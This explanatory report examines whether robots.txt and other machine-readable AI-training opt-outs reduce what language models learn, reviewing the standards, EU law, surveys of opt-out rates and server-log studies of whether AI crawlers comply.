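# Do machine-readable opt-outs reduce what AI models learn about the opted-out content?

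## How an opt-out is supposed to keep content out of a model

A machine-readable opt-out is a statement, in a form software can read, that a website owner refuses to let content be used to train AI models. It usually goes in robots.txt, a text file at the root of a website that lists which pages automated visitors may fetch. In 2023, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published instructions for blocking its bots (Euronews, 2024), and other developers offer similar controls. These opt-outs now have legal consequences under European law. Whether they change what a model learns is a separate, empirical question, and the answer depends on how text gets into the model.

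### From web page to parameters

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Web pages enter its training data through training crawlers, which are programs that visit pages in bulk and save copies. OpenAI runs a training crawler called GPTBot, and Anthropic runs one called ClaudeBot. Developers also use Common Crawl, a public archive of the web whose crawler is called CCBot. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, describes this archive as the main source of web data for training AI models. A page can therefore reach a developer by several routes, some of which its owner may never have heard of.

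The developer next builds a pretraining corpus, the large body of text a model first trains on. The developer extracts the text from the saved pages, removes duplicates, filters the text, and mixes in other material such as books and code. When OpenAI launched GPTBot, a spokesperson told VentureBeat that the company filters out sources with paywalls, sources known to gather personal information, and text that violates its policies.

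In pretraining, the model predicts how a stretch of text from the corpus continues, and the training software compares the prediction with the real continuation. The software then adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, to make the prediction slightly better next time. After training on trillions of words, the finished model consists only of these parameters. It contains no folder of source documents, so nobody can open it and delete one website's contribution. Blocking a crawler therefore affects only future training, as Fox (2026) points out in *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers*.

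An opt-out can stop a crawler from fetching a page, or it can lead the developer to discard the page after fetching it. The website's server log shows whether a crawler visited. Discarding happens inside the company, so outsiders have to infer it from published corpora or the model's behaviour.

### How robots.txt works

Martijn Koster, a Dutch software engineer, devised the protocol in 1994 for the benefit of site owners who did not want search engines visiting every page. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, issued it as a formal specification in 2022, written by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, in *RFC 9309*. A robots.txt file consists of groups. Each group opens with one or more User-Agent lines, which name crawlers, and continues with Allow and Disallow lines, which give paths on the site. A short file might read:

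```
User-Agent: GPTBot
User-Agent: CCBot
Disallow: /

User-Agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
Allow: /drafts/published/
```

GPTBot and CCBot match the first group and may not fetch anything, because every path begins with the slash that the group disallows. ClaudeBot has no group of its own, so it follows the asterisk group. It may fetch the whole site except the drafts folder, but it may fetch the published drafts inside that folder because the longest matching rule takes precedence. Crawlers may fetch any page that matches no rule. The asterisk group applies only to crawlers without their own group, so a common mistake is to ban all crawlers from a folder and then write a more lenient group for one bot, which lets that bot into the folder.

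By default, a crawler may fetch anything from a site that has no robots.txt and whose server returns a "not found" error. It must assume a complete ban only if the server itself is failing. Crawlers may keep a copy of robots.txt and should refresh it within 24 hours, so a new rule can take a day to reach them.

A robots.txt file cannot block a crawler. Koster and colleagues write that the rules "are not a form of access authorization" and advise owners who need real protection to use something like a password. Nottingham and Krishnan (2025), in *IAB AI-CONTROL Workshop Report*, likewise distinguish declarative measures, such as robots.txt and terms of service, from active ones, such as paywalls and selectively blocking crawlers.

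The protocol also covers only fetching and has no way to specify what may be done with a page afterwards. *Google's Illyes* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google repeated this point in an October 2026 video. A Disallow line for GPTBot works as a training opt-out only because OpenAI uses that crawler to gather training data. To refuse training in general, an owner has to list every such crawler by name and keep the list current.

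### Signals that refer to use

Other signals are meant to restrict a particular use of content. Google-Extended, for example, is listed in robots.txt like a crawler, but it controls what Google does with pages that its ordinary crawlers collect anyway. Google's *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* presents it as a control over the training of Gemini, Google's family of models. According to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Google-Extended*, it also covers the use of pages to support answers in the Gemini app and in Vertex AI, Google's service for business customers. Opting out through Google-Extended does not remove a site from Google Search.

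In 2025, the network company Cloudflare introduced Content Signals, which site owners set by adding a line to robots.txt such as `Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no`. Leaving out a signal neither grants nor refuses permission, so an owner can permit search, refuse training and leave the use of pages in AI answers unspecified. An IETF working group on AI preferences is drafting a similar line, `Content-Usage: train-ai=n`. IETF's *AI Preference Attachment* (2025) allows it in either robots.txt or an HTTP header, the information that a server sends with each page.

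The TDM Reservation Protocol, or TDMRep, is named after text and data mining, the legal term for the automated analysis of large amounts of content. An owner can express the reservation in a dedicated file, an HTTP header or a meta tag, a label in a page's code that readers do not see. Few owners use it. In October 2026 Lawenda collected the signals on five national webs in Europe and found that TDMRep was the main mechanism for no more than 1.73% of the opt-outs in each. Crawler rules and Content Signals accounted for more than 93%.

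Some sites put a "noai" tag on individual pages. A crawler has to fetch a page to read its tag, so if robots.txt blocks the page, a crawler that follows robots.txt never reads the tag. PPC Land describes this order of precedence for Google's own tags.

### The shared token of October 2026

On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each announced support for a common training opt-out in robots.txt. Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, had written the specification and submitted it to the IETF on the same day under the name draft-kelley-aipref-training-preference-signal-00. Instead of a crawler's name, the User-Agent line carries what Kelley calls a policy token. This is the draft's own example, as Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reproduces it:

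```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

The group disallows AI training on the whole site except the press kit. Kelley stresses that the draft "introduces no new directive names and no new grammar". That is its practical advantage over the Content-Signal and Content-Usage lines. Google's existing software, for example, drops lines it does not recognise, whereas the token is a valid name under the 2022 standard and the lines beneath it are ordinary.

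Sasson (2026) explains in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that, contrary to normal robots.txt behaviour, an asterisk group never applies to the token. A robots.txt file that bans every crawler from every page therefore expresses no training preference under the new scheme, and neither did any other robots.txt file that existed when Kelley published the draft. The token also does not block crawling, so a training crawler that respects it may still request the page, and the developer is supposed to keep the page out of training later. Compliance will therefore be harder to check from outside than compliance with a crawler block, because a visit in the server log no longer counts as a violation.

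As of early November 2026 none of the companies had begun to honour the token, and their plans differ in timing and scope.

| Company | Planned start | What a site-wide token opt-out will refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1 February 2027 | Training only; a separate page-level setting covers AI answers |
| Google | Early 2027 | Gemini training, and also answers in the Gemini app and Vertex AI, unless the file has its own rule for Google-Extended |
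| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | Training of its foundational generative models; existing crawler rules stay in force |
| Anthropic | No date; work has started | AI training, as the draft defines it |

Google's reading comes from a post by John Mueller, quoted at length in Schwartz's *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (2026). Microsoft will let a tag or header on a single page override the site-wide preference, and on 1 March 2027 it will stop treating two older tags, NoArchive and NoCache, as AI opt-outs. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* promises further details at launch, which may settle which rule applies when a site's token conflicts with its GPTBot rule. Sasson wrote that Anthropic had announced nothing by 30 October, but Rijo reports a message from Kelley to the working group saying that the company had already begun to implement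 the draft.

The token is not yet a standard. Kelley's proposal is an individual draft, which anyone can submit to the IETF, and Cooper (2026) notes in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that more than 1,000 arrive each year. The working group has adopted two other drafts, one for the vocabulary of preferences and one for attaching them to content, and may or may not adopt Kelley's. Cooper expects that this may hardly matter if the largest companies deploy the token anyway. The token takes its definition of "AI training" from the vocabulary draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026). There is no equivalent token for search or for the use of pages in AI answers, and the working group is still arguing over how to define use in AI answers.

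### Legal force in the European Union

The 2019 copyright directive permits text and data mining of any content the miner can lawfully access, including by commercial AI developers. Its Article 4(3) makes an exception where the rightholder has reserved this use "by machine-readable means". Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to identify and respect these reservations. A voluntary code of practice details this duty, and most of the largest American and European model companies have signed it. Cooper reports that signatories commit to follow sites' machine-readable preferences.

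The right to opt out belongs to the copyright holder, who may not control the website where the signal has to be set. A novelist, for example, cannot edit the robots.txt of a fan site that hosts a chapter of the novel. In a 2024 position paper for a standards workshop, OpenAI called robots.txt an incomplete solution because many creators do not control the sites where their work appears, and because people quote, review and repost it elsewhere. Copyright also protects a text's wording but not its facts, which others are free to restate, so a model could still learn what the reserved pages reported even if its developer complied fully with the law.

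### Learning a text and looking it up

An AI assistant can produce information from a web page without having learned it in training. Many assistants search the web or open pages while composing an answer, which the industry calls grounding. *Explaining grounding* (Rijo, 2026) defines it as connecting a model's output to retrieved source material. An assistant that quotes an article published this morning has looked it up, because no model is trained that quickly.

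AI companies use separate software to load pages when a user asks a question. ChatGPT-User is one of these live fetchers. Fox distinguishes live fetching from crawling for training and from answering with an existing search index, and finds that most user-triggered fetchers ignore robots.txt. If a publisher blocks GPTBot and still sees its articles in ChatGPT, they may have come from a live fetch or a search index rather than from training. Any test of what a model learned therefore has to run with web access switched off.

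### What "learning" can mean

Suppose a regional newspaper is the only outlet to investigate a bridge repair, and it reports what the contractor charged. A model might have learned from the article in several ways. If it can continue the opening paragraph word for word, it shows verbatim memorisation. If it can give the price in its own words, it has source-specific knowledge, meaning facts that a model could have learned only, or mainly, from one publisher. The article may also have very slightly improved the model's general capability, which is its performance on broad tests that do not depend on any one publisher, such as reading comprehension or arithmetic.

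A model can learn from content in one of these senses and not in another. It may know the price but be unable to reproduce a single sentence of the article. It may also lose both the price and the wording and still score the same on every broad test. Evidence about one kind of learning is therefore a poor guide to the others, and much of the disagreement over whether opt-outs "work" arises because people measure different kinds.

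### Removing a source and removing a subject

All the opt-out signals above lead to source-based exclusion, which removes documents based on where they were published. Content-based exclusion removes documents or words based on what they say, wherever they appeared. In the bridge example, the newspaper's opt-out removes its own pages but leaves in the council minutes that record the same price and any copies of the article reposted on other sites. A content-based filter for the bridge contract would target all of these, and would also remove pages whose publishers had never objected to training.

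Source-based exclusion suits a newspaper that wants to protect its own work. It is poorly suited to keeping a model from learning about a dangerous subject, such as how to make a pathogen more transmissible, because the subject is spread over many sites and each owner decides alone whether to opt out. Canary strings, unique markers that authors place inside a document so that developers can filter it out, are less tied to the source because they stay in copies of the text, provided that whoever copies it keeps the marker.

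### The effect as a comparison between two models

A model that answers a question about an opted-out article correctly may have learned the answer elsewhere, and a model that answers wrongly might have done so with the article in its corpus. Neither observation shows what the opt-out did. The effect of an opt-out is a counterfactual: the difference between a model trained with the content and the same model trained without it. Let D be the full corpus, S the documents that the opt-out removes, and the score any test of interest, such as the share of questions about the newspaper's reporting that a model answers correctly. Then:

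```
effect of removing S = average score of models trained on D
                       − average score of models trained on D without S
```

Averages are needed because training involves chance. Two runs on the same corpus start from different random parameters and process the documents in a different order, so their final scores differ slightly. Comparing last year's model with this year's does not isolate the effect of the opted-out pages, since the developer will have changed much else as well.

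The definition leaves open some choices that affect the answer, including whether the second model trains on less text or whether other text replaces the missing pages. If no text is added, a lower score on a broad test could reflect the smaller quantity of text rather than what the missing pages contained.

Another choice is whose opt-out to count. Imagine that two newspapers both report the price of a bridge, and that one report is enough for a model to learn it. Removing only one newspaper then has no effect on whether the model learns the price, but removing both has a large effect. The effects of individual opt-outs therefore do not add up to their combined effect. Even if one publisher's opt-out changed nothing, opt-outs in general may still have an effect.

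### What has to go right

For an opt-out to reduce what a model learns, every one of these conditions has to hold:

1. Somebody sets a signal. Most ordinary sites carry none, and a signal protects only the paths that it covers.

2. The crawler obeys, or the developer discards the page afterwards. Both are voluntary in the technical sense, whatever the law requires.

3. No other copy enters the corpus. An older crawl may hold the page from before the owner opted out. There may also be a secondary copy, meaning the same text, or a close version of it, at an address other than the one that carries the signal.

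4. Nobody else states the same facts, or at least not often enough for a model to pick them up.

Preventing verbatim memorisation does not require the fourth condition. If every copy of the article is gone from the training data, the model has no wording to reproduce, even if a hundred other pages give the price of the bridge. Keeping source-specific knowledge out of the model requires all four conditions. General capability is harder to reduce than either, because the remaining text can teach the same skills without containing any facts from the missing pages.

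## Surveys of websites: who opts out and how much text that covers

Few websites opt out of AI training, although the share is much higher among the most popular ones. Lawenda's October 2026 survey covered the domains that Common Crawl had recorded under the country-code endings of Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany. Of the 3,445,751 sites that responded, 45,837 (1.33%) opted out. The rate ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic.

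Lawenda counted a site as opting out only if it refused AI use specifically, for instance by banning a named AI crawler from the whole site in robots.txt or by setting the Content Signal `ai-train=no`. This excluded files that ban all crawlers without mentioning AI. Including them would have made the range 1.19% to 4.03%.

### Platform defaults

Many of these opt-outs probably weren't the site owner's choice. Shop platforms and hosting companies often write robots.txt for their customers, so Lawenda compared the files with the companies' templates. Vendor defaults, which apply unless the owner changes them, accounted for 78% of opt-outs on the Czech list and 71% on the Slovak one, but only 15% to 20% in the other three countries.

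Most of the Czech and Slovak opt-outs come from Shoptet, an e-commerce platform that serves both markets. Its default template permits search but opts out of training. In archived files from 25 Shoptet shops, the training opt-out appeared on 23 between mid-August and mid-September 2026, which suggests that a single software release added it. Without this template, the Czech opt-out rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84% and the Slovak rate from 2.94% to 0.88%.

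Owners rarely change these settings. About 60% of Czech shops on Shoptet and 95% of Polish shops on IdoSell, another platform, have the default refusal. Where owners have to turn the refusal on themselves, few do. Only 0.19% of Squarespace sites use its setting, and at most 2.09% of the listed sites behind Cloudflare use the robots.txt that Cloudflare manages for customers.

The Shoptet opt-outs can't have affected models much so far. They are too recent to have influenced any model trained before August 2026, and they cover online shops, so they remove hardly any news or reference text. Common Crawl can also keep collecting the shops' pages, because the opt-outs are Content Signals rather than crawler bans. Each developer that uses the archive would have to discard those pages itself.

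### What lists from Common Crawl miss

Lawenda's lists of domains come from Common Crawl's archive, so a survey based on them will tend to miss the sites that opt out most effectively. Common Crawl's crawler obeys robots.txt, and blocking it is a common way to opt out. A site that blocks it rarely enters the archive, and therefore rarely appears on the lists.

To measure the error, Lawenda drew 10,000 domains at random from the Slovak registry, which publishes every registered .sk domain name. Of the 7,787 that responded, 4.30% opted out (95% confidence interval 3.87% to 4.78%). The rate was 2.94% among sites on the Common Crawl list and 4.78% among the rest. Bans on CCBot explain nearly all of the gap, since 0.35% of the sites on the list had one, against 2.75% of the rest. Opt-outs that did not name CCBot were about equally common in both groups, at 2.59% of the sites on the list and 2.03%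 of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

The list therefore missed about a third of Slovak opt-outs. It also overrepresented defaults, which accounted for 71% of opt-outs on the list but 30% in the random sample. Cloudflare's managed file blocks CCBot, and 46 of the 47 sampled sites that used the file were missing from the list, so the 2.09% above is almost certainly too low. Cloudflare (2025) reported that more than 3.8 million domains used the file. The size of the error outside Slovakia is unknown because the other four registries do not publish their lists.

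Even a correction of this size leaves the overall rate below 10%. Reports that a quarter or more of the web has opted out come from surveys of a different population.

### Popular sites and counting rules

In Lawenda's data, sites on a worldwide popularity ranking opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as unranked sites in the same country. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) covers only the million sites that Chrome users visit most, which account for about 95% of page loads in that browser. Of these sites, 10.6% banned GPTBot outright. The rate varied by topic, from 4.0% of shopping sites to more than 14% of sites about news and politics.

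Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, looked up old robots.txt files for the domains in C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three public training corpora built from Common Crawl. In April 2024, 26.5% of the 2,000 domains that supplied the most text banned at least one of the crawlers they tracked, compared with 3.4% of a random sample of domains found in all three corpora.

The results also depend on what each survey counts. HTTP Archive's *SEO* (2025) and Calvano's *AI Bots and Robots.txt* (2025) give the share of sites whose robots.txt mentions GPTBot, whether to block or allow it. Andrews's *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt* reports a 2026 survey of 11,100 popular landing pages by Zyte, which sells web-scraping tools. Andrews counts both sites that name an AI crawler and sites that ban all crawlers.

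| Survey | Sites | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawenda, 2026 | Listed sites in five countries | Refusal of AI use | 0.70–3.82% |
| Lawenda, 2026 | 131 German sites in the world's top 10,000 | Refusal of AI use | 31.3% |
| HTTP Archive, 2025 | Broad web crawl, desktop sites | Any mention of GPTBot | 4.5% |
| Calvano, 2025 | Top 1,000 | Any rule for GPTBot | Almost 21% |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025 | Top million | Full ban on GPTBot | 10.6% |
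| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025 | Top 1,000 | Full ban on GPTBot | 25.2% |
| Andrews, 2026 | 11,100 popular landing pages | Named AI crawler in a Disallow rule | 12.7% |
| Andrews, 2026 | The same pages | The above, or a ban on all crawlers | 39.9% |

The 39.9% figure needs the most careful interpretation because more than two thirds of it consists of general bans, some of which may predate the dispute over AI. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that only 4.0% of the top million sites ban Google's search crawler. Some sites ban all crawlers except Google's, but this probably doesn't explain the whole difference. A general ban still keeps out training crawlers that comply with it, so it belongs in an estimate of what crawlers may collect, but it is weak evidence that the site's owner objects to training.

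### From sites to text

A model trains on text, so the share of sites matters less than the share of words. Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The two shares are related like this:

```
share of text that opts out = share of sites that opt out
                              × (average text per opted-out site
                                 ÷ average text per site)
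```

In a hypothetical web of 1,000 sites, 990 are small sites with 20 pages each and ten are newspapers with 2,000 pages each. If five of the newspapers opt out, they make up 0.5% of the sites but hold about a quarter of the pages.

Longpre and colleagues estimated that sites with a ban supplied 5.0% of the tokens in C4, 5.6% in Dolma and 6.6% in RefinedWeb. Such sites made up 3.4% of the domains in their random sample, so a site with a ban held roughly one and a half to two times as much text as the average site. Among the largest domains, bans covered 20% to 33% of the tokens. The share for a whole corpus is much lower because most of its text comes from millions of smaller sites, which seldom opt out.

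Even 5% to 7% overstates what any one developer would have lost by obeying robots.txt, because Longpre and colleagues counted a domain's text as restricted if the site banned any one of several organisations, including the Internet Archive. In the 2,000 largest domains of C4, bans on OpenAI covered 25.9% of tokens, bans on Anthropic and Common Crawl 13.3% each, bans on Google's AI crawler 9.8% and bans on Meta 4.1%. Meta would have lost very little of this text, mainly because site owners had not thought to list its crawler. In Lawenda's data, between 20% and 42% of the sites that opt out by naming crawlers still name only one company's.

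Longpre and colleagues also found that websites' terms of service restrict 45% of C4, a figure that often appears beside the 5%. Websites write these terms for people to read, and most crawlers ignore them.

These token counts are more than two years old, and bans were spreading quickly at the time. The restricted share of the three corpora had been about 1% in mid-2023. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti provide a later figure from a sample of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational pages filtered from Common Crawl. They took only pages from the million most popular sites. More than 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 came from sites that by August 2025 barred Common Crawl from those pages. Opt-outs therefore cover a good deal of the text that developers most want, though in this case the owners objected after Common Crawl had already copied the pages.

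### Reputable news and misinformation

News publishers opt out more than almost anyone else. In the largest domains of the three corpora, bans covered nearly 45% of news tokens by April 2024, up from 3% a year earlier. Reputable news sites opt out far more often than misinformation sites. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which assesses the accuracy of news outlets. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones banned at least one AI crawler from the whole site, against 9.1% of the misinformation sites. Many misinformation sites have no robots.txt file, and as a share of all working sites the figures are about 58% and 7%.

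The gap between reputable and misinformation sites grew quickly. In September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced GPTBot, 23% of the reputable sites had such a ban, and by January 2024 half did. Popularity alone does not explain the gap, since ten of the 14 most popular misinformation sites that the researchers could check banned no AI crawlers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti similarly found that 55.4% of outlets with high factual accuracy banned GPTBot, compared with 3.7% of those with low accuracy. But they used the same ratings, so their result does not confirm that the ratings are sound.

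Excluding the pages of sites that opt out would change the mix of news in a corpus. Suppose a corpus holds nine reputable articles for every misinformation article, and that sites with and without a ban publish the same number of articles. Removing 60% of the reputable articles and 9% of the misinformation articles leaves about four reputable articles for every misinformation article. Actual corpora may have shifted in the same direction. In FineWeb, the larger collection from which FineWeb-Edu comes, the share of tokens from outlets with high factual accuracy fell from 0.46% in the first release of 2020 to 0.26% in 2025. Opt-outs may have contributed, but the web and the set of pages that Common Crawl visited also changed over those years.

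Models would not necessarily become less accurate. Those percentages are tiny, and the share of FineWeb that passes an automated test of educational quality rose slightly, from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since. Developers can also filter out unreliable sites or buy access to reputable ones. The *Washington Post* and *Le Monde*, for example, allow OpenAI's crawlers under licensing agreements and ban others. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues did not examine training corpora or test models, so their finding is only about which pages a crawler that complies with opt-outs could collect.

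That difference may be smaller in practice than in robots.txt. The same researchers requested each site's home page under a neutral name and then again as ClaudeBot. Of the sites that had answered the neutral request, 24.8% of the reputable ones and 25.6% of the misinformation sites refused ClaudeBot. Few of the misinformation sites had declared such a policy. The researchers also tried Anthropic-AI, another name that site owners associate with Anthropic, and 56 misinformation sites refused both names, though only one of them had banned both in robots.txt.

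### Requests without a record of compliance

Surveys of robots.txt miss blocks that a server enforces but robots.txt doesn't list, and there may be many of these. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, reports that more than 20% of the web is behind Cloudflare's network and that the company has blocked AI training crawlers by default on new domains since July 2025. Cloudflare applies such a block to the crawler's request, so it doesn't have to appear in the site's robots.txt.

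A declared opt-out has the opposite weakness, since a crawler can ignore it. None of the surveys checked whether crawlers stayed away or whether developers discarded the pages they had fetched. A Shoptet shop's robots.txt, for example, doesn't show whether any AI company trained on the shop's content.

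## Server logs: do training crawlers obey?

In controlled tests, OpenAI's and Anthropic's training crawlers stayed away from sites that banned them completely, but the crawler of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, did not. The evidence comes from server logs, which record the time of each request, the page requested, the visitor's network address and the name the visitor gave, called the user agent. Researchers who run their own sites can change robots.txt and see how each crawler responds.

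### An experiment on university websites

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives*, analysed 40 days of logs from 36 university websites. They recorded 130 bots that identified themselves by name, only some of which belonged to AI companies. On one busy site, they also replaced robots.txt several times with increasingly strict versions. One confined bots to part of the site, and the last banned them from all of it.

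They scored each bot with a compliance ratio:

```
compliance ratio = requests that robots.txt permits
                   ÷ all requests from that bot
```

Under a full ban, a bot may request only robots.txt, because it has to read that file to learn about the ban. A bot that reads the file and requests nothing else therefore scores 1.

Under the full ban, GPTBot and ClaudeBot both scored 1.000, where the score is the share of a bot's requests that complied. Bytespider, ByteDance's training crawler, scored 0.028, so about 97 of every 100 requests it made were for banned pages. AI data scrapers, the class of bots that collect training data, scored 0.771 together.

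The class score is an average across bots, so it doesn't show how often a typical training crawler breaks the rules. If three bots obeyed perfectly and one scored 0.1, the average would be 0.775, almost the same as the class score, but a site owner would have a problem with only one of the four.

The ratio also depends on how often a bot reads robots.txt. Suppose two bots each fetch the same ten banned pages. One reads robots.txt once and scores 0.09 (1 of 11 requests), while the other reads it 90 times and scores 0.90 (90 of 100 requests). A developer needs to fetch a page only once to put it in a training corpus, so a bot could copy an entire small site and still score well if it checked robots.txt often enough. Only a score at or very near 1 is good evidence that the crawler did not get the text.

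A perfect compliance score also doesn't show how much crawling the ban prevented, because without it some bots might have taken thousands of pages and others might have fetched only robots.txt.

### GPTBot's low score under the partial ban

When robots.txt left part of the site open, GPTBot's compliance score was only 0.305, meaning that about seven in ten of its requests were for pages outside the permitted part. Yet it obeyed the full ban perfectly, even though bots in the study generally complied less as the rules became stricter. Kim and colleagues don't explain this.

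GPTBot may have broken the new rules because it was still following an old copy of robots.txt. The standard lets crawlers keep a copy for a day, and some keep it longer. If an old copy was the cause, the violations should cluster just after the researchers tightened the rules, and the timestamps in the log could show whether they do.

GPTBot may also have parsed the rules incorrectly. To follow a partial ban, a crawler must combine an Allow line with a Disallow line and work out which takes precedence, while a full ban needs only one Disallow line. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, note that different programs interpret the same robots.txt file differently, and that about 1% of the sites they studied had mistakes in their files.

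Deliberate disobedience seems less likely, because a company that meant to ignore robots.txt would have little reason to respect the stricter version. But a few weeks of data from one site are too little to be sure, and a single burst of visits at the wrong moment could have produced this score. For now, there is better evidence that GPTBot complies with a ban on the whole site than with a ban on everything except a press kit.

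### Two websites that banned everyone

Liu and colleagues set up two small websites with basic text, images and links. One site's robots.txt file banned all crawlers through the asterisk group, and the other's banned every AI crawler by name. They linked to both sites from pages they controlled, such as personal websites, and logged all requests from September 2024 to March 2025. They identified crawlers by user agent and network address.

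Nine AI crawlers came without an invitation, and seven of them obeyed. The table adds what Liu and colleagues found in the operators' documentation.

| Crawler | Operator | Main purpose | Promise to obey robots.txt | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI | Training | Yes | Obeyed |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | Training | Yes | Obeyed |
| CCBot | Common Crawl | Public archive used for training | Yes | Obeyed |
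| Meta-ExternalAgent | Meta | Training | None found | Obeyed |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | Training | None found | Read robots.txt and ignored it |
| Amazonbot | Amazon | AI search | Yes | Obeyed |
| Applebot | Apple | AI search | Yes | Obeyed |
| OAI-SearchBot | OpenAI | AI search | Yes | Obeyed |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI | Live fetching | Yes | Visited once without reading robots.txt |

Every training crawler whose operator had publicly promised to respect robots.txt did so, and the only one that broke the rules came from an operator that had made no such promise. Meta's crawler obeyed without a documented promise, so the lack of one doesn't prove bad intentions. According to PPC Land, OpenAI removed its commitment for ChatGPT-User from its documentation in December 2025. Anthropic says that all three of its bots respect robots.txt.

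Of the 21 AI crawlers on Liu and colleagues' list, 12, including PerplexityBot, did not visit either site in six months, so the test cannot show whether they would have obeyed the ban. They may have respected it without leaving a trace, but they more likely never found the two obscure websites.

### Why the two studies sound opposed

From their summaries alone, these studies seem to disagree. Kim and colleagues conclude that relying on robots.txt to prevent scraping is risky, while Liu and colleagues write that "most large AI companies currently do respect robots.txt". Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues' review of earlier work likewise reports "moderate compliance" from one study and that major AI crawlers "generally respect" the rules from another.

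Most of the difference comes from which bots each study counts. Kim and colleagues' warning covers 130 bots of many kinds, and some of the worst results concern bots that don't collect training data, such as AI search crawlers, which rarely checked robots.txt. Liu and colleagues' more reassuring statement is about the crawlers of large AI companies. They also found that 20 of 23 third-party crawlers that fetch pages for ChatGPT apps never requested robots.txt.

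The studies also used different rules. Liu and colleagues tested only full bans, so they could not have observed a result like GPTBot's score under the partial ban.

Both studies found that, among the training crawlers that matter most here, GPTBot and ClaudeBot obeyed a full ban and Bytespider did not. The studies used different sites, run by different teams, with overlapping lists of bots, so their agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone.

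### How far three small tests can be trusted

These are still very few sites. One belonged to a university, two were new and nearly empty, and none held the kind of text that AI developers pay for. A company might treat a newspaper with a million articles differently, although a large publisher is more likely to notice and sue.

Indirect evidence from many more sites suggests that CCBot obeys bans. In Lawenda's Slovak sample, sites that banned CCBot rarely appeared on the Common Crawl list. If the crawler ignored bans, they would have appeared more often. The few that did appear may have added the ban after Common Crawl visited, or Common Crawl may have recorded an address without copying the page.

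A crawler that rarely rereads robots.txt can keep collecting pages after the owner has opted out. Liu and colleagues warn that even crawlers that generally comply may do this. In a short experiment, the delay looks like disobedience. Pages collected during the delay can stay in a training corpus for years.

### False names

Anyone can send a request under the name GPTBot. To find impostors, a site owner can check whether the request came from a network address that the real operator has published. HUMAN Security, a company that sells bot detection, counts a crawler as verified only if both the name and the address match, and describes impersonation of AI crawlers as widespread. This check fails if the operator publishes no addresses. Anthropic published none for ClaudeBot when Liu and colleagues did their study, so Liu and colleagues searched for reports from other site owners who had seen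 ClaudeBot at similar addresses.

Impostors using a crawler's name can lower its compliance score but can't raise it. If an impostor had used GPTBot's name to take banned pages from the university site, GPTBot's score would have fallen below 1, so impostors don't cast doubt on the perfect scores. The low scores are less certain, because some of the violations that Kim and colleagues recorded probably came from impostors. Impostors are unlikely to explain Bytespider's score, however, since Liu and colleagues saw the same behaviour on other sites after checking the addresses.

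### Crawlers that look like browsers

The opposite deception is more serious. A company could run one crawler under its own name that follows opt-outs and a second that identifies itself as Chrome or Safari. The named crawler's compliance ratio would be 1.000 even though the company was still collecting the opted-out pages.

Unidentified traffic of this kind is common. *AI web scrapers* (2025) includes a site owner's log covering 15 hours. It lists 26,825 requests under randomised versions of Safari's user agent, compared with 4,079 from ClaudeBot and 699 from GPTBot. Scrapy, an open-source scraping tool, made another 34,123 requests even though the owner had banned it by name in robots.txt the day before. The log doesn't show who used the false Safari names or whether they wanted the pages for AI, and the Scrapy requests could have come from anyone because the tool is free to use.

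Researchers have to examine AI systems' output to connect anonymous visits to particular companies. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) used unique markers in web pages to trace text in an AI system's answer back to the visit that had collected it. The study obtained user agents for 18 systems, six of which returned text collected by a visitor with an ordinary browser name. Kimi, an assistant from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, appeared to rotate through a long list of names, possibly to avoid detection.

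This is better evidence than a server log, but it isn't evidence about training, because an assistant can return a marker it has just found by searching the web. Some of the systems seem to have received the text from a search engine rather than from their own crawler. The study does show that AI companies obtain web pages in ways that a list of declared crawlers doesn't cover.

Blocking crawlers by name at the server doesn't solve this either. It would stop Bytespider, which gives its real name and ignores the rules, but not a crawler that calls itself Safari. The server has to recognise that kind of crawler by its behaviour or other technical traces. Many site owners already prefer blocking by name at the server to using robots.txt. Liu and colleagues found that 1,433 of the 10,000 most popular sites refused requests from two Anthropic user agents in October 2024, and only 35 of those also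 restricted them explicitly in robots.txt.

### Cloudflare's accusation against Perplexity

The best-known dispute over undeclared crawling began in August 2025, when Cloudflare published a report on Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine. According to *terms.txt* (2026), Cloudflare found that Perplexity used undeclared user agents and changing networks to fetch pages from sites that had disallowed its declared crawler.

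Perplexity rejected the report, saying that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's automated browser traffic for Perplexity's. It also argued that its software opens pages to answer users' questions, which it considers different from crawling the web to build a dataset.

Both companies had a commercial interest in the dispute, since Cloudflare sells protection against bots and Perplexity depends on access to websites. Outsiders cannot easily tell whose traffic it was, because the requests did not include a company's name.

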